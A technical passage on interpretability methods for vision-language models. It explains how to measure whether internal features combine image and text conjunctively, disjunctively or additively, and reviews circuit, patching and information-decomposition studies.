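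To check this, the researcher can compute the interaction from the value before the threshold, called the pre-activation. It is w · h + c, where h is the model's activation vector, w is the latent's encoder direction and c is a constant. The constant cancels in the interaction:

interaction before the threshold = w · (h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀)

If this is close to zero while the latent's activation has a large interaction, the encoder's threshold created the interaction. The vector in brackets doesn't depend on the dictionary. If that vector is zero, the model combines the two inputs additively at that point, and no latent in any dictionary can have an interaction in its pre-activation.

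A researcher can also introduce a threshold unintentionally by recording only whether a feature is active. The additive pattern (0, 1, 1, 2) then becomes (0, 1, 1, 1) and looks disjunctive. If the researcher counts only activations above 1.5, the same pattern becomes (0, 0, 0, 1) and looks conjunctive.

### The scale of measurement

A smooth change of scale can have a similar effect. Models first compute raw scores, called logits, and then convert them to probabilities. For a choice between two answers, the conversion is

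probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the difference between their logits. Suppose the image and the text each add 2 to x, so that they are perfectly additive on this scale. If x starts at −4, the probabilities for the four runs are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, with an interaction of +0.28. If it starts at 0, they are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, with an interaction of −0.28. The same additive contributions look partly conjunctive in the first case and partly disjunctive in the second.

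Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, because the components of a language model add their contributions on roughly that scale. An increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. This argument applies to the model's answers, but a feature's activation has no obviously right scale. The raw value is a sensible default because the next layer receives it or, for a latent, the decoder uses it.

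A change of scale that keeps the values in order can remove an interaction if each factor always pushes the result the same way, but it can't remove a crossing interaction, where one factor reverses the effect of the other. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, gives this general rule. XOR is a crossing interaction because the text raises the feature's value without the image and lowers it with the image.

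Exact AND and OR patterns also keep their form under any strictly increasing change of scale. Equal values stay equal, so (0, 0, 0, 1) always becomes three equal low values and one higher one. A change of scale can, however, remove the interaction from a noisy pattern. For feature B, this would happen if the new scale made the step from 2.6 to 2.8 as large as the step from 0.1 to 2.4, but few researchers would have a reason to use such a scale.

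A mild interaction is easier to remove by changing the scale. Activations of 1, 2, 2 and 4 have an interaction of +1, but their logarithms to base 2 are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which are additive. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they test whether two drugs strengthen each other. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting results on two or more scales if the right one is uncertain. That is good advice for features too, especially when the interaction is small compared with the separate effects.

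The size of the change in the input also matters. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth function, the interaction is limited by the product of how much the change moves the first factor, how much it moves the second, and how strongly the function curves. For f = v + t + vt, if v and t each go from 0 to 1, each separate effect is 1 and the interaction is 1. If they go from 0 to only 0.5, each separate effect falls to 0.5, but the interaction falls to 0.25.

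In their experiments, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, when the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With larger changes to the prompt, the correlation fell to about 0.51 on two other tasks. A replacement photograph that closely resembles the original can therefore make a feature look more additive than a very different one would.

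### When latents compete

A TopK sparse autoencoder has no fixed threshold. It keeps only the k latents with the largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a ReLU acts on each latent separately, while TopK makes each latent's activation depend on the others. A latent can therefore switch off because another latent became stronger, even if its own pre-activation didn't change.

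This can create interactions that the model doesn't have. The table shows two invented cases with k = 1. Each list gives the values for neither modality, image only, text only and both:

| Case | Latent before selection | Rival latent | Latent after selection | Interaction before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival responds to the text | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 → −1 |
| Rival is always active | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 → +2 |

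In the first case, the latent depends only on the image, but the text seems to suppress it. In the second, an additive latent looks like a perfect AND because it can exceed the competing latent only when both inputs contribute.

Real dictionaries keep more than one latent, but some latents can still exclude most of the others. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an extreme case, an autoencoder trained on the model Evo1 in which 79% of the latents were never active because others always outranked them. A few latents with highly variable pre-activations were selected nearly every time. If adding an image strengthens such dominant latents, weaker ones can become inactive regardless of their own relation to the image.

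Competition could also bias a whole survey of latents. An input with both modalities may contain more content than an input with one, so more latents would compete for the same k places. Some would drop out only in the run with both inputs, which lowers f₁₁ and makes the interaction more negative.

BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, selects the largest values across a whole batch rather than for each input separately. If the test uses this rule with all four runs in one batch, whether a feature stays active in one run can depend on the values in the others. Using pre-activations, the values before selection, avoids both problems. Researchers who report interactions for a TopK dictionary should give them both before and after selection.

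### Averaging over examples

Four runs on one photograph and one caption describe the feature's behaviour only for that pair. Researchers therefore repeat the runs on many examples, but an average can hide what happens in each. Suppose a feature is conjunctive on half of the examples and disjunctive on the other half:

| Examples | f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁, f₁₁ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
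| Second half | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 |

The average looks perfectly additive, although no single example is. It is better to compute the interaction for each example, plot the distribution, and report how many examples fall into each class. If the classes differ between groups of examples, such as questions about colour and questions about counting, the feature may have no single kind of dependence.

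Averaging the absolute values prevents the cancellation but causes other problems. *INTER* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) applied the interaction formula to the logits of the words that vision-language models produced, replacing the image with random noise and the text with an empty string. On MME, a test with yes-or-no questions, the average absolute interaction ranged from 0.07 for mPLUG-Owl2 to 2.10 for Qwen-VL. All the averages were above zero, which the paper took as evidence that the models use image and text jointly.

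But an average of absolute values is above zero if even one interaction isn't exactly zero, so noise alone could produce that result. The average also combines AND and OR interactions in one number. Another of their findings is more convincing. Answers to MME questions were more often correct when the signed interaction for the answer word was higher. But this finding is about the models' answers and doesn't show which internal features interact.

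Every average is also taken over a particular set of inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the effect reported in a patching experiment as an average over a stated population of tests. For a feature, that population includes the photographs, texts, baselines and prompt wording.

The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made trivial changes to multiple-choice prompts for text-only language models, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When such a change altered the model's answer, about half of the important interactions between words changed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. These interactions concern the model's output, so features inside a model may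 be more or less stable. It would still be unwise to classify a feature from a single prompt template.

### Uncertainty over thousands of latents

An interaction is noisier than a single effect because it combines four runs instead of two. If each run has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the image effect has a standard deviation of √2 σ, or about 1.41σ, and the interaction has a standard deviation of 2σ. The runs for one example usually share some of their noise, so it is better to estimate the uncertainty from the data. One way is the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples examples with replacement, keeping each example's four runs together, and recomputes the average interaction.

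Testing a whole dictionary also produces false positives. If none of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 had an interaction, about 819 would still appear to have one at the usual 5% significance level. A strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves a level of about 0.000003 for each latent.

For example, suppose a latent has an average interaction of 0.30 over 200 examples, with a standard deviation of 2 between examples. The standard error is 2/√200, or 0.14. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, which excludes zero. The corrected interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.96, so the evidence is too weak to call the interaction positive. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the latents the researcher reports.

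Even after correction, the latents with the largest measured interactions usually have smaller true interactions, because they rank highest partly due to noise that inflated their measurements. To avoid this bias, a researcher can choose latents using one half of the examples and measure their interactions again on the other half.

To test whether a feature is additive, the researcher should decide in advance how large an interaction can be ignored, for example 10% of the smaller of the two separate effects. The feature counts as additive only if the interaction's whole confidence interval lies within that margin and both separate effects are clearly different from zero. An interaction that isn't significantly different from zero is not enough evidence, because there may be too few examples to detect it. Calling a feature irrelevant requires the same kind of evidence that all three differences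 are small enough to ignore. Features that meet none of the criteria should stay unclassified.

### Three modalities

A model that reads video frames, sound and text needs eight runs, one for each combination of present and absent inputs. With a third digit for the sound, the three-way term is

f₁₁₁ − f₁₁₀ − f₁₀₁ − f₀₁₁ + f₁₀₀ + f₀₁₀ + f₀₀₁ − f₀₀₀

The three-way interaction equals the interaction between image and text when sound is present, minus their interaction when sound is absent. It measures whether sound changes how image and text combine.

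The sign is harder to interpret than with two modalities:

| Feature is active when | Each pair's interaction, third modality absent | Three-way term |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs are present | 0 | +1 |
| At least one is present | −1 | +1 |
| At least two are present | +1 | −2 |

A three-way AND and a three-way OR both have a three-way term of +1, so a researcher needs the pair terms to tell them apart.

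Noise also grows with the number of inputs. If each run has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the three-way term has a standard deviation of √8 σ, or about 2.83σ. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) warns that even small noise in a network's output can strongly affect higher-order terms. Each additional input doubles the number of runs, so four inputs need 16 and ten need 1,024.

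The eight-run design is also useful for a model that reads only images and text, if the researcher treats the question and the caption as separate inputs. Suppose a feature stands for "the object the question asks about is red", and either the photograph or the caption can supply the colour. The baseline for the question is another question of the same form. The feature is active when the original question is present with the photograph, the caption or both. The interaction between the photograph and the caption is therefore −1 when the question is present and 0 when it is absent. A single two-by-two design would miss that the feature is disjunctive in its evidence and conjunctive between the evidence and the question.

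## Testing whether the feature affects the answer

Four runs can show that a feature is conjunctive, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, a researcher can estimate how much the feature adds to the answer's score, then change the feature in a new run and see what happens to the answer.

### Contribution

A feature's contribution to an answer is its activation times the effect of its direction on the answer's logit:

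contribution = z × (d · ∇y)

Here z is the activation, d is the feature's direction and y is the logit. If the model chooses between two answers, y can be the difference between their logits. The gradient ∇y gives the rate at which y changes with each number in the layer's activation vector, so d · ∇y is the change in y per unit of the feature. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) add up this product over features and layers to trace caption words back to parts of an image.

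A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by its effect per unit, and both can depend on the inputs. Suppose a feature for "the car is red" has an activation of 1 when the photograph shows a red car and 0 otherwise, whatever the text. Later layers use it only if the question asks about the car's colour, so its effect per unit is 2 with that question and 0 with any other. Its contribution is then 2 when the model receives both the photograph and the question, and 0 when it receives only one or neither. The contribution is conjunctive even though the activation depends only on the image, so the interaction term is worth computing for contributions as well as for activations.

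The gradient is reliable only for small changes. It can be zero for a feature that would matter if another feature weren't already producing the same effect, and it can overstate the effect of a feature whose influence levels off. A contribution is therefore an estimate that needs a causal test.

### Setting the feature to its full-run value

The test copies one number from a run with both modalities into a run with only one:

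1. Run the model on both inputs and record the feature's activation, z_full.
2. Replace one input with its baseline, run the model again and record z_one.
3. Repeat the run from step 2, but at the same layer and token position change the activation vector h to h + (z_full − z_one)d.
4. Check whether the answer changes to the one from the full run.

Yang and colleagues use the same update to set transcoder features to chosen values. The update changes the activation vector at a given position only along the feature's direction.

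As an example with invented numbers, take a photograph of a red car beside a blue house. The original question is "What colour is the car?" and its baseline is "What colour is the house?" The score is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". A feature for "the object the question asks about is red" raises the score by 0.8 per unit:

| Run | Activation | Contribution | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
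| Question about the car | 3.0 | 2.40 | +2.50 | Red |
| Question about the house | 0.2 | 0.16 | −1.00 | Blue |
| Question about the house, feature set to 3.0 (predicted) | 3.0 | 2.40 | +1.24 | Red |
| Question about the house, feature set to 3.0 (measured) | 3.0 | – | +0.90 | Red |

The predicted rise is (3.0 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 2.24. The measured rise is only 1.90, because later layers don't respond in exact proportion. The scores of the two original runs differ by 3.50, so the feature restores 1.90/3.50, or 54%, of the difference. This rise is enough to make the model answer "red" to a question about a blue house.

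The reverse change, lowering the feature to 0.2 in the full run, should reduce the score from 2.50 to 0.26, which still leaves "red" ahead. So the feature is sufficient to change the answer in the other run but not necessary for "red" in the full run, because other features also favour "red".

A conjunctive feature should pass the test starting from either single-modality run. For the text-only run, the researcher would keep the question about the car and use a photograph of a blue car. A disjunctive feature's activation is already close to its full value in either single-modality run, which leaves almost nothing to change, so the test has to start from the run with neither input.

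Any large enough change to a layer can disturb an answer, so the researcher should also try adding a random vector of the same length. If that turns "blue" into "red" just as often, the result is weak evidence that the feature itself affects the answer. The researcher can also check that setting the feature to 3.0 doesn't change the answer to an unrelated question, such as how many windows the house has.

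### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The same distinctions apply to the connections between a model's parts. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. It describes components that feed into the same later component as forming an AND, OR or ADDER gate. In an AND gate the later component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each input adds its own amount.

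They built each gate into a one-layer toy model with two attention heads, A and B. Each head outputs 1 when present, except that B outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. With x for the sum of the two outputs, the gates are:

| Gate | Output | Neither, A only, B only, both | Loss from removing A when B is present | Gain from adding A when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
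| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 0, 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

These match conjunctive, disjunctive and additive dependence, with components in place of modalities. However, both inputs to an AND gate could come from the image, so finding an AND gate isn't evidence that the model combines image and text. To be evidence of that, the gate must have one input that depends on the image and another that depends on the text.

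Most circuit searches only remove parts, and they recover OR gates incompletely. A greedy search tests connections one at a time. If an OR gate has inputs A and B, removing A doesn't change the output because B still works, so the search discards A permanently. Removing B would then destroy the output, so the search keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Searches that learn a mask over all connections also tend to keep only one input, because keeping a second makes the circuit larger without improving the result. Which input they keep depends on the mask's starting values.

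Searches that estimate every effect from gradients can miss both heads of an OR gate. With both heads present in the toy OR gate, x is 2 and the output is flat at 1, so both gradients are zero. The contribution formula also misses both heads. It is also wrong for the AND gate, where it assigns each head a contribution of 1 although the total output is only 1.

Chen and colleagues propose running every search twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Connections that appear only with noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only with denoising belong to OR gates, and those that appear with both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to return about the same number of connections. If one returns far more, many ADDER connections appear in only one list and are misclassified.

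The researchers tested this on GPT-2 small, a text-only model, using three tasks, including completing a sentence with the right name. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. Removing a second connection from an AND gate did little further damage, while removing a second from an ADDER gate did much more. Removing whole circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing equally large circuits found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed less.

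Combining the directions also gave more consistent results. On the name task, with circuits of 1,000 connections and 30 random starts, it reduced the average difference between two circuits by about 90 connections for the mask method and 22 for the greedy one. The reduction was only about 5 for the gradient method, which misses OR connections altogether and so has fewer alternatives to choose between.

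Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits didn't reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better than circuits found by noising alone. The circuits mainly add information about how the parts work together. On the name task, OR gates usually joined components with the same function, which suggests that these components back each other up, while AND gates joined components with different functions. ADDER gates contributed most to the output. The proportions of the three gates depended on the search method, so they can't be taken as a property of GPT-2.

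The claim that any circuit consists of these three gates is too strong. In an XOR gate, removing one input when both are present changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does adding one when both are absent. Both searches would therefore find the connection, and the method would wrongly label it ADDER. Comparing the outputs for all four combinations of inputs would avoid this mistake.

### Conjunctions that no single feature holds

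A model can need both modalities for an answer without having any conjunctive feature at the layer under study, because it can compute the conjunction in a later layer. If a feature at the studied layer is additive, a later neuron with a high enough threshold can turn its sum into an AND. Such a neuron could also combine two single-modality features, one for the image and one for the question.

Attention can also make the answer depend jointly on the question and the image. The question can determine how much the answer position attends to each image token, while the image determines what those tokens contain. Attention multiplies these weights by the tokens' contents, so its output can depend on both modalities even if every earlier feature depends on only one.

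The conjunction may arise only at the final choice. Suppose the score for "red" minus the score for "blue" starts at −3, and the image and the text each add 2. The difference is −3 with neither input, −1 with either one alone, and +1 with both. The effects are additive, but the model outputs "red" only when both inputs are present, because only then is the difference positive.

To test for this, a researcher can start from the run with neither modality and set an image-driven feature alone, a text-driven feature alone, and then both to their values from the full run. If the answer appears only when both are set, the model combines the two somewhere after the layer containing those features. The interaction term of the logits then shows whether the model computed the AND itself or whether the AND arose only from selecting the highest-scoring answer.

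### Tracing circuits in Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues apply the idea of contribution to every link between transcoder features in Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter version. For a source feature s and a target t, which can be another feature or a logit, they compute

attribution = a × w

where a is the activation of s and w is how much t rises per unit of s. To calculate w, they fix the attention weights and other non-linear steps at their values for the prompt in question. The links then add up exactly to the target's value before its threshold. Experts group features with similar roles by hand to obtain a readable circuit.

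In the main causal test, the researchers gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. They suppressed the mid-layer visual features for Mars and switched on those from a separate run with a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. Because the words stayed the same, the test shows that image-driven features control the answer, but it doesn't show whether those features also depend on the text.

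Yang and colleagues also report features that "jointly encode" visual and semantic concepts, which appear from around layer 20. One represents Mars both as a word and as a picture, and contributes the most to the answer. This description fits a disjunctive feature at least as well as a conjunctive one, since Yang and colleagues don't say that the word and the picture are both needed.

A better candidate for an AND comes from a picture of a hand with six fingers, for which the model wrongly completed "The number of fingers in the image is" with "five". The researchers found no feature for six in the circuit, but a visual feature for hands led to features for five and then to the answer. They also saw features for the number two, and suggest that these respond to the concept of a hand together with a "say a number" feature. The hand comes from the picture and the request for a number from the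 words, so the features for two may need both. Removing each influence separately would show whether they do.

A target with one link from the image and one from the text can be additive or conjunctive, depending on its threshold, so the links alone don't show which it is. The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, so any effect the question has by directing attention to one part of the picture is included in w and not shown separately.

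Yang and colleagues studied one model, Gemma. They intervened on a version with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the changes in its answers qualitatively. They often found several near-duplicate visual features in the same circuit. These could act as an OR gate, in which case deleting one would make it look unimportant.

### From image patches to caption words

Damianos and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in the same model. They trained both at every layer, with 40,960 features each. For a noun or adjective in a caption, they added up the contributions of the features at each image patch, removed the ten patches with the highest totals, and measured how far the word's probability fell.

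In the examples presented, transcoders selected patches that fitted the word better than those autoencoders selected, and removing them lowered the word's probability more. Transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in their targets unexplained and autoencoders left 4.8%, so reconstruction quality doesn't explain the difference. Transcoders probably do better because they imitate what the MLP does to its input instead of describing its output. But the comparison rests on a small number of examples.

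As a control, they paired photographs with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" The patches with the highest totals had no visible connection to the answer, and removing them changed almost nothing. The image features therefore mattered for captions but not for arithmetic, as we would expect if the text determines whether the model uses the image. But the answers differed too, so this doesn't test joint dependence. A closer test would keep one photograph and compare how much the same feature contributes to the same answer word under two questions.

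The features were also far from representing one concept each. Only 4 of the 40,960 were active for a single word, and about half were active for between 21 and 100 different words. Summing over layers can also count the same influence more than once, because an early feature's gradient includes its effect through later features. The sum is safer for ranking patches than for estimating what share of an answer came from the image.

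### One task, two circuits

A model that can count bananas both in a picture and in a list of words might use the same components for both. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* with five tasks: counting, arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and judging the mood of a scene. Each task had an image version and a text version with matching questions. The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

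For each version, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP neuron at every position, and took the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. These circuits contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for images. The researchers then measured how much the two circuits overlapped beyond chance. The average was 18%, with large differences between positions:

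| Position | Overlap between the circuits | Effect of swapping this part between the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Image or text that holds the evidence | Almost none | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little change |
| Last token, where the answer begins | 38% | Little change |

The swaps are more informative than the overlap. At the question, the two circuits share few components, yet either set works in both versions. Nikankin and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. The measured overlap may therefore be too low, since a search can pick different members of a group of interchangeable components. Their search used gradients to estimate the effect of removing components, and gradient-based methods are the worst at finding OR gates. They averaged each gradient over five points between two prompts, which probably recovers some of the components that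 a single gradient would miss.

The circuits that process the evidence also differ in function between images and text. The vectors at the image tokens become similar to their text counterparts only in late layers, after information from them has passed to the question tokens. The researchers therefore copied the late vectors back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image versions rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap to the text versions. Doing the same for the text versions produced smaller gains in about 79% of cases, so extra computation explains only part of the improvement.

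These results do not demonstrate joint dependence, because the evidence was always in either the image or the text, never in both. The units studied were also heads and neurons, not dictionary features. The shared components near the answer are compatible with either-or dependence on the evidence. To test that, a researcher could supply the picture and the list together, then disable each circuit's evidence components separately and both sets at once. If the model still gave the same answer with either set disabled but not with both, it would be combining the two sources like an OR gate.

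### Features that visual training changed

Another way to find features that matter for images is to compare a vision-language model with the text-only model it came from. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaVA-MORE, whose language model is Llama 3.1 8B. They continued training Llama's sparse autoencoders on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 questions about images. Each feature kept the same index in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction had rotated.

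They selected the features that were active on visual questions and whose directions were among the quarter that had turned most, about 5% of all features. They then filtered these using spatial questions and neutral prompts, as Batra and colleagues later did.

To test the effect on answers, Naghashyar and colleagues removed one direction v at a time from the text tokens:

y ← y − (y · v)v

Here y is the activation vector and v has length 1. They measured accuracy on Visual Spatial Reasoning, a test in which the model judges statements about where objects are. For each feature they used the statements with the relation that activated it most:

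| Relation | Change in spatial accuracy (points) | Change on general image questions | Change after removing random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | −15.54 | −0.10 | −0.88 |
| Across from | −12.77 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Below | −11.19 | −0.80 | +1.08 |
| At the right side of | −10.21 | −0.30 | −1.71 |
| Left of | −9.05 | −0.40 | −0.95 |
| Beside | −7.98 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

These effects are large for single directions and specific to spatial questions. However, they are the largest found, and were measured on statements chosen to suit each feature, so they don't represent a typical feature.

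To find out where the features get their input, the researchers replaced the image tokens with an average embedding and used gradients to estimate each attention head's influence. A few heads in the middle layers had the largest estimated influence, and one of them attended to the relevant objects across several related questions. The features therefore appear to depend on the image, and removing the features changes the answers.

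It remains unclear whether the features are conjunctive. Every test statement requires both the image and the text, so we can't tell from a fall in accuracy after removing a feature which of the two it depends on. The neutral prompts may also have filtered out some conjunctive features before the test. Removing the features at the text tokens was suitable, since these tokens come after the image and can depend on both.

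### Do task-specific features combine?

In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) tested whether two sets of features that each help with a task help more when both are strengthened. The tests used Qwen3-VL-8B, with simple computer-generated scenes and seven types of question. A sparse autoencoder at layer 21 supplied 32,768 features. The "pattern" set contained features that were more active on one type of task than on others, and the "global" set contained features that distinguished reasoning questions from plain captioning.

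Zeroing the pattern set changed 57% of the model's answers, and zeroing both sets changed 77%. Applying a scale factor of 2 to the pattern set raised accuracy on the test questions by 0.37 points. Applying a factor of 0.5 to both sets lowered accuracy by 1.71 points; Zhou chose this factor to make the total change equally large. On NLVR2, a test with natural photographs, accuracy rose by 2.54 points and fell by 6.29 points, respectively. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere, and reports that their average directions point partly against each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.33.

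The comparison has a serious problem. Zhou's formula changes the activation vector by

Σ (λ − 1) zⱼ dⱼ

where λ is the scale factor. A factor of 2 doubles the features, but a factor of 0.5 halves them. If the experiment followed the formula, it compared strengthening one set with weakening two, and a loss of accuracy in the second case wouldn't be surprising. Some of the results don't fit the formula either. At layer 10, a factor of 1 should have changed nothing, but accuracy fell by 16 points. The evidence for interference is therefore weak. A fair test would use the same factor for no set, each set alone and both, and then compute the interaction term of the score.

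Zhou changed features only at image tokens. In the usual layout, these tokens come before the question and can't depend on it, so the study shows at most that image-driven features affect the answer. The features can still differ between tasks because the pictures differ. For example, the scenes for pattern questions contain a special panel of coloured tiles.

### Vision, language and robot actions

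A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five such models in more than 420,000 trials, most of them simulated. One experiment removed the instruction and kept the images. The table gives success rates for two groups of tasks, one where the scene largely reveals the goal and one where it leaves several goals open:

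| Model | Clear scene, with instruction → without | Ambiguous scene, with instruction → without |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |

Without an instruction, the success rate of the fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to 0% even in clear scenes. The other four models mostly needed both the images and the instruction to succeed in ambiguous scenes. In clear scenes, the images were often enough, and for OpenVLA-OFT they almost always were. A complete two-by-two design would also need trials with the instruction and a blank camera image.

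The models' internal activations reflected the instruction even when their behaviour didn't. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from late-layer activations with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. A researcher who looked only at activations would have concluded that the model was following the instruction.

Grant and colleagues also ran a version of the full-run test on a whole pathway. They recorded activations in the vision-language part of π0.5 while it had the correct instruction, and copied them into trials without an instruction. Success on the ambiguous tasks rose from 6% to 80%, compared with 90% for normal trials. This shows that the pathway carries the information the missing instruction would have supplied. Because the test copies all the pathway's activations at once, it can't show whether that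 information is in conjunctive features or in separate features for the scene and the instruction.

Copying activations from a different task (the source task) can also override the current scene. In π0.5, the robot's movements then resembled the source task more than the current one 99.6% of the time. On a physical robot arm, the researchers moved the source task's object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, and the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. So the copied activations specified a location, and the robot didn't use the camera image to correct it.

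The results for single features were much weaker. Depending on the model, removing one feature had no effect on behaviour in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations the researchers tried. They attribute this to redundancy, with each concept spread over several features. If so, these features work like the inputs of an OR gate, and removing them one at a time can't distinguish a useless feature from one with a backup. Removing whole groups of features could tell them apart, as could restoring one feature at a time in trials without the instruction.

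## Separating shared from joint information about the answer

Changing a feature and observing the model's answer tests one example at a time, while information theory can summarise a whole dataset. It measures how much information the image and the text each provide about the answer, how much of that information overlaps (redundancy), and how much is available only when both are present (synergy). A short calculation shows that redundancy and synergy measure something different from disjunctive and conjunctive dependence, although the terms sound interchangeable.

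### Three equations, four unknowns

The entropy of an answer Y is its uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. With four options the maximum is 2 bits. The mutual information between an input X and the answer is the average drop in uncertainty from learning X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

With an image and a text we can compute this for the image alone, for the text alone, and for both together. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the joint amount into four parts: redundancy R, which either input provides; unique information U_image and U_text, which only one of them provides; and synergy S, which only the two together provide. The parts must satisfy

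- I(image; Y) = R + U_image
- I(text; Y) = R + U_text
- I(image, text; Y) = R + U_image + U_text + S

These three equations have four unknowns. They determine S − R but not S or R itself, so the method needs a further definition.

Researchers who study multimodal models mostly use the decomposition that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014. It assumes that redundancy and unique information depend only on how each input relates to the answer, not on how images and texts are paired. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore consider every joint distribution that leaves those two relations unchanged, and find the one in which image and text together provide the least information about the answer. Synergy is the amount by which the information that image and text actually provide together exceeds this minimum.

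### AND and OR in bits

The target can also be a feature inside the model, such as a conjunctive feature that is 1 if both inputs have the relevant content and 0 otherwise. Suppose each input has the content half the time, independently of the other. The feature is then 1 in a quarter of cases, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If the image lacks the content, the feature is 0 and no uncertainty remains. If the image has it, the feature depends on the text, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the image alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The text alone provides the same amount, and both together provide all 0.811 bits.

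To find the synergy, we can pair the inputs differently:

| Image | Text | Feature | Real probability | Probability after re-pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Re-pairing keeps each input's relation to the feature the same. For example, the image is 1 and the feature is 0 in a quarter of cases in both columns. But image and text now always agree, so the second input adds nothing to the first, and the joint information drops to 0.311 bits. It can't be lower, because one input alone already provides that much. The synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits, the redundancy is 0.311 bits, and there is no unique information.

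A disjunctive feature gives exactly the same result. If we swap 0 and 1 in both inputs and in the output, AND becomes OR, and relabelling values doesn't change how much information they carry. The same method gives the values for other kinds of dependence, again with independent, evenly split inputs:

| Feature | Interaction term | Redundancy | Unique information | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
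| Conjunctive (AND) | +1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disjunctive (OR) | −1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive or (XOR) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Single-modality (image) | 0 | 0 | 1 (image) | 0 |
| Irrelevance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Synergy can't identify an AND, since the additive feature has twice as much of it, and redundancy can't identify an OR. The interaction term can tell an AND from an OR because it depends on which input state is labelled "content present" and which output state is labelled "feature active". Mutual information doesn't change when these labels are swapped with their opposites, and swapping them turns an AND into an OR.

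### When image and text agree

The values also depend on the data. If image and text are perfect copies of each other, AND and OR are the same function of a single bit. Either input then reveals the feature completely, so both gates have 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. Between the two extremes, the values for either gate are:

| How often image and text agree | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
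| 50% (independent) | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 100% (copies) | 1.00 | 0 |

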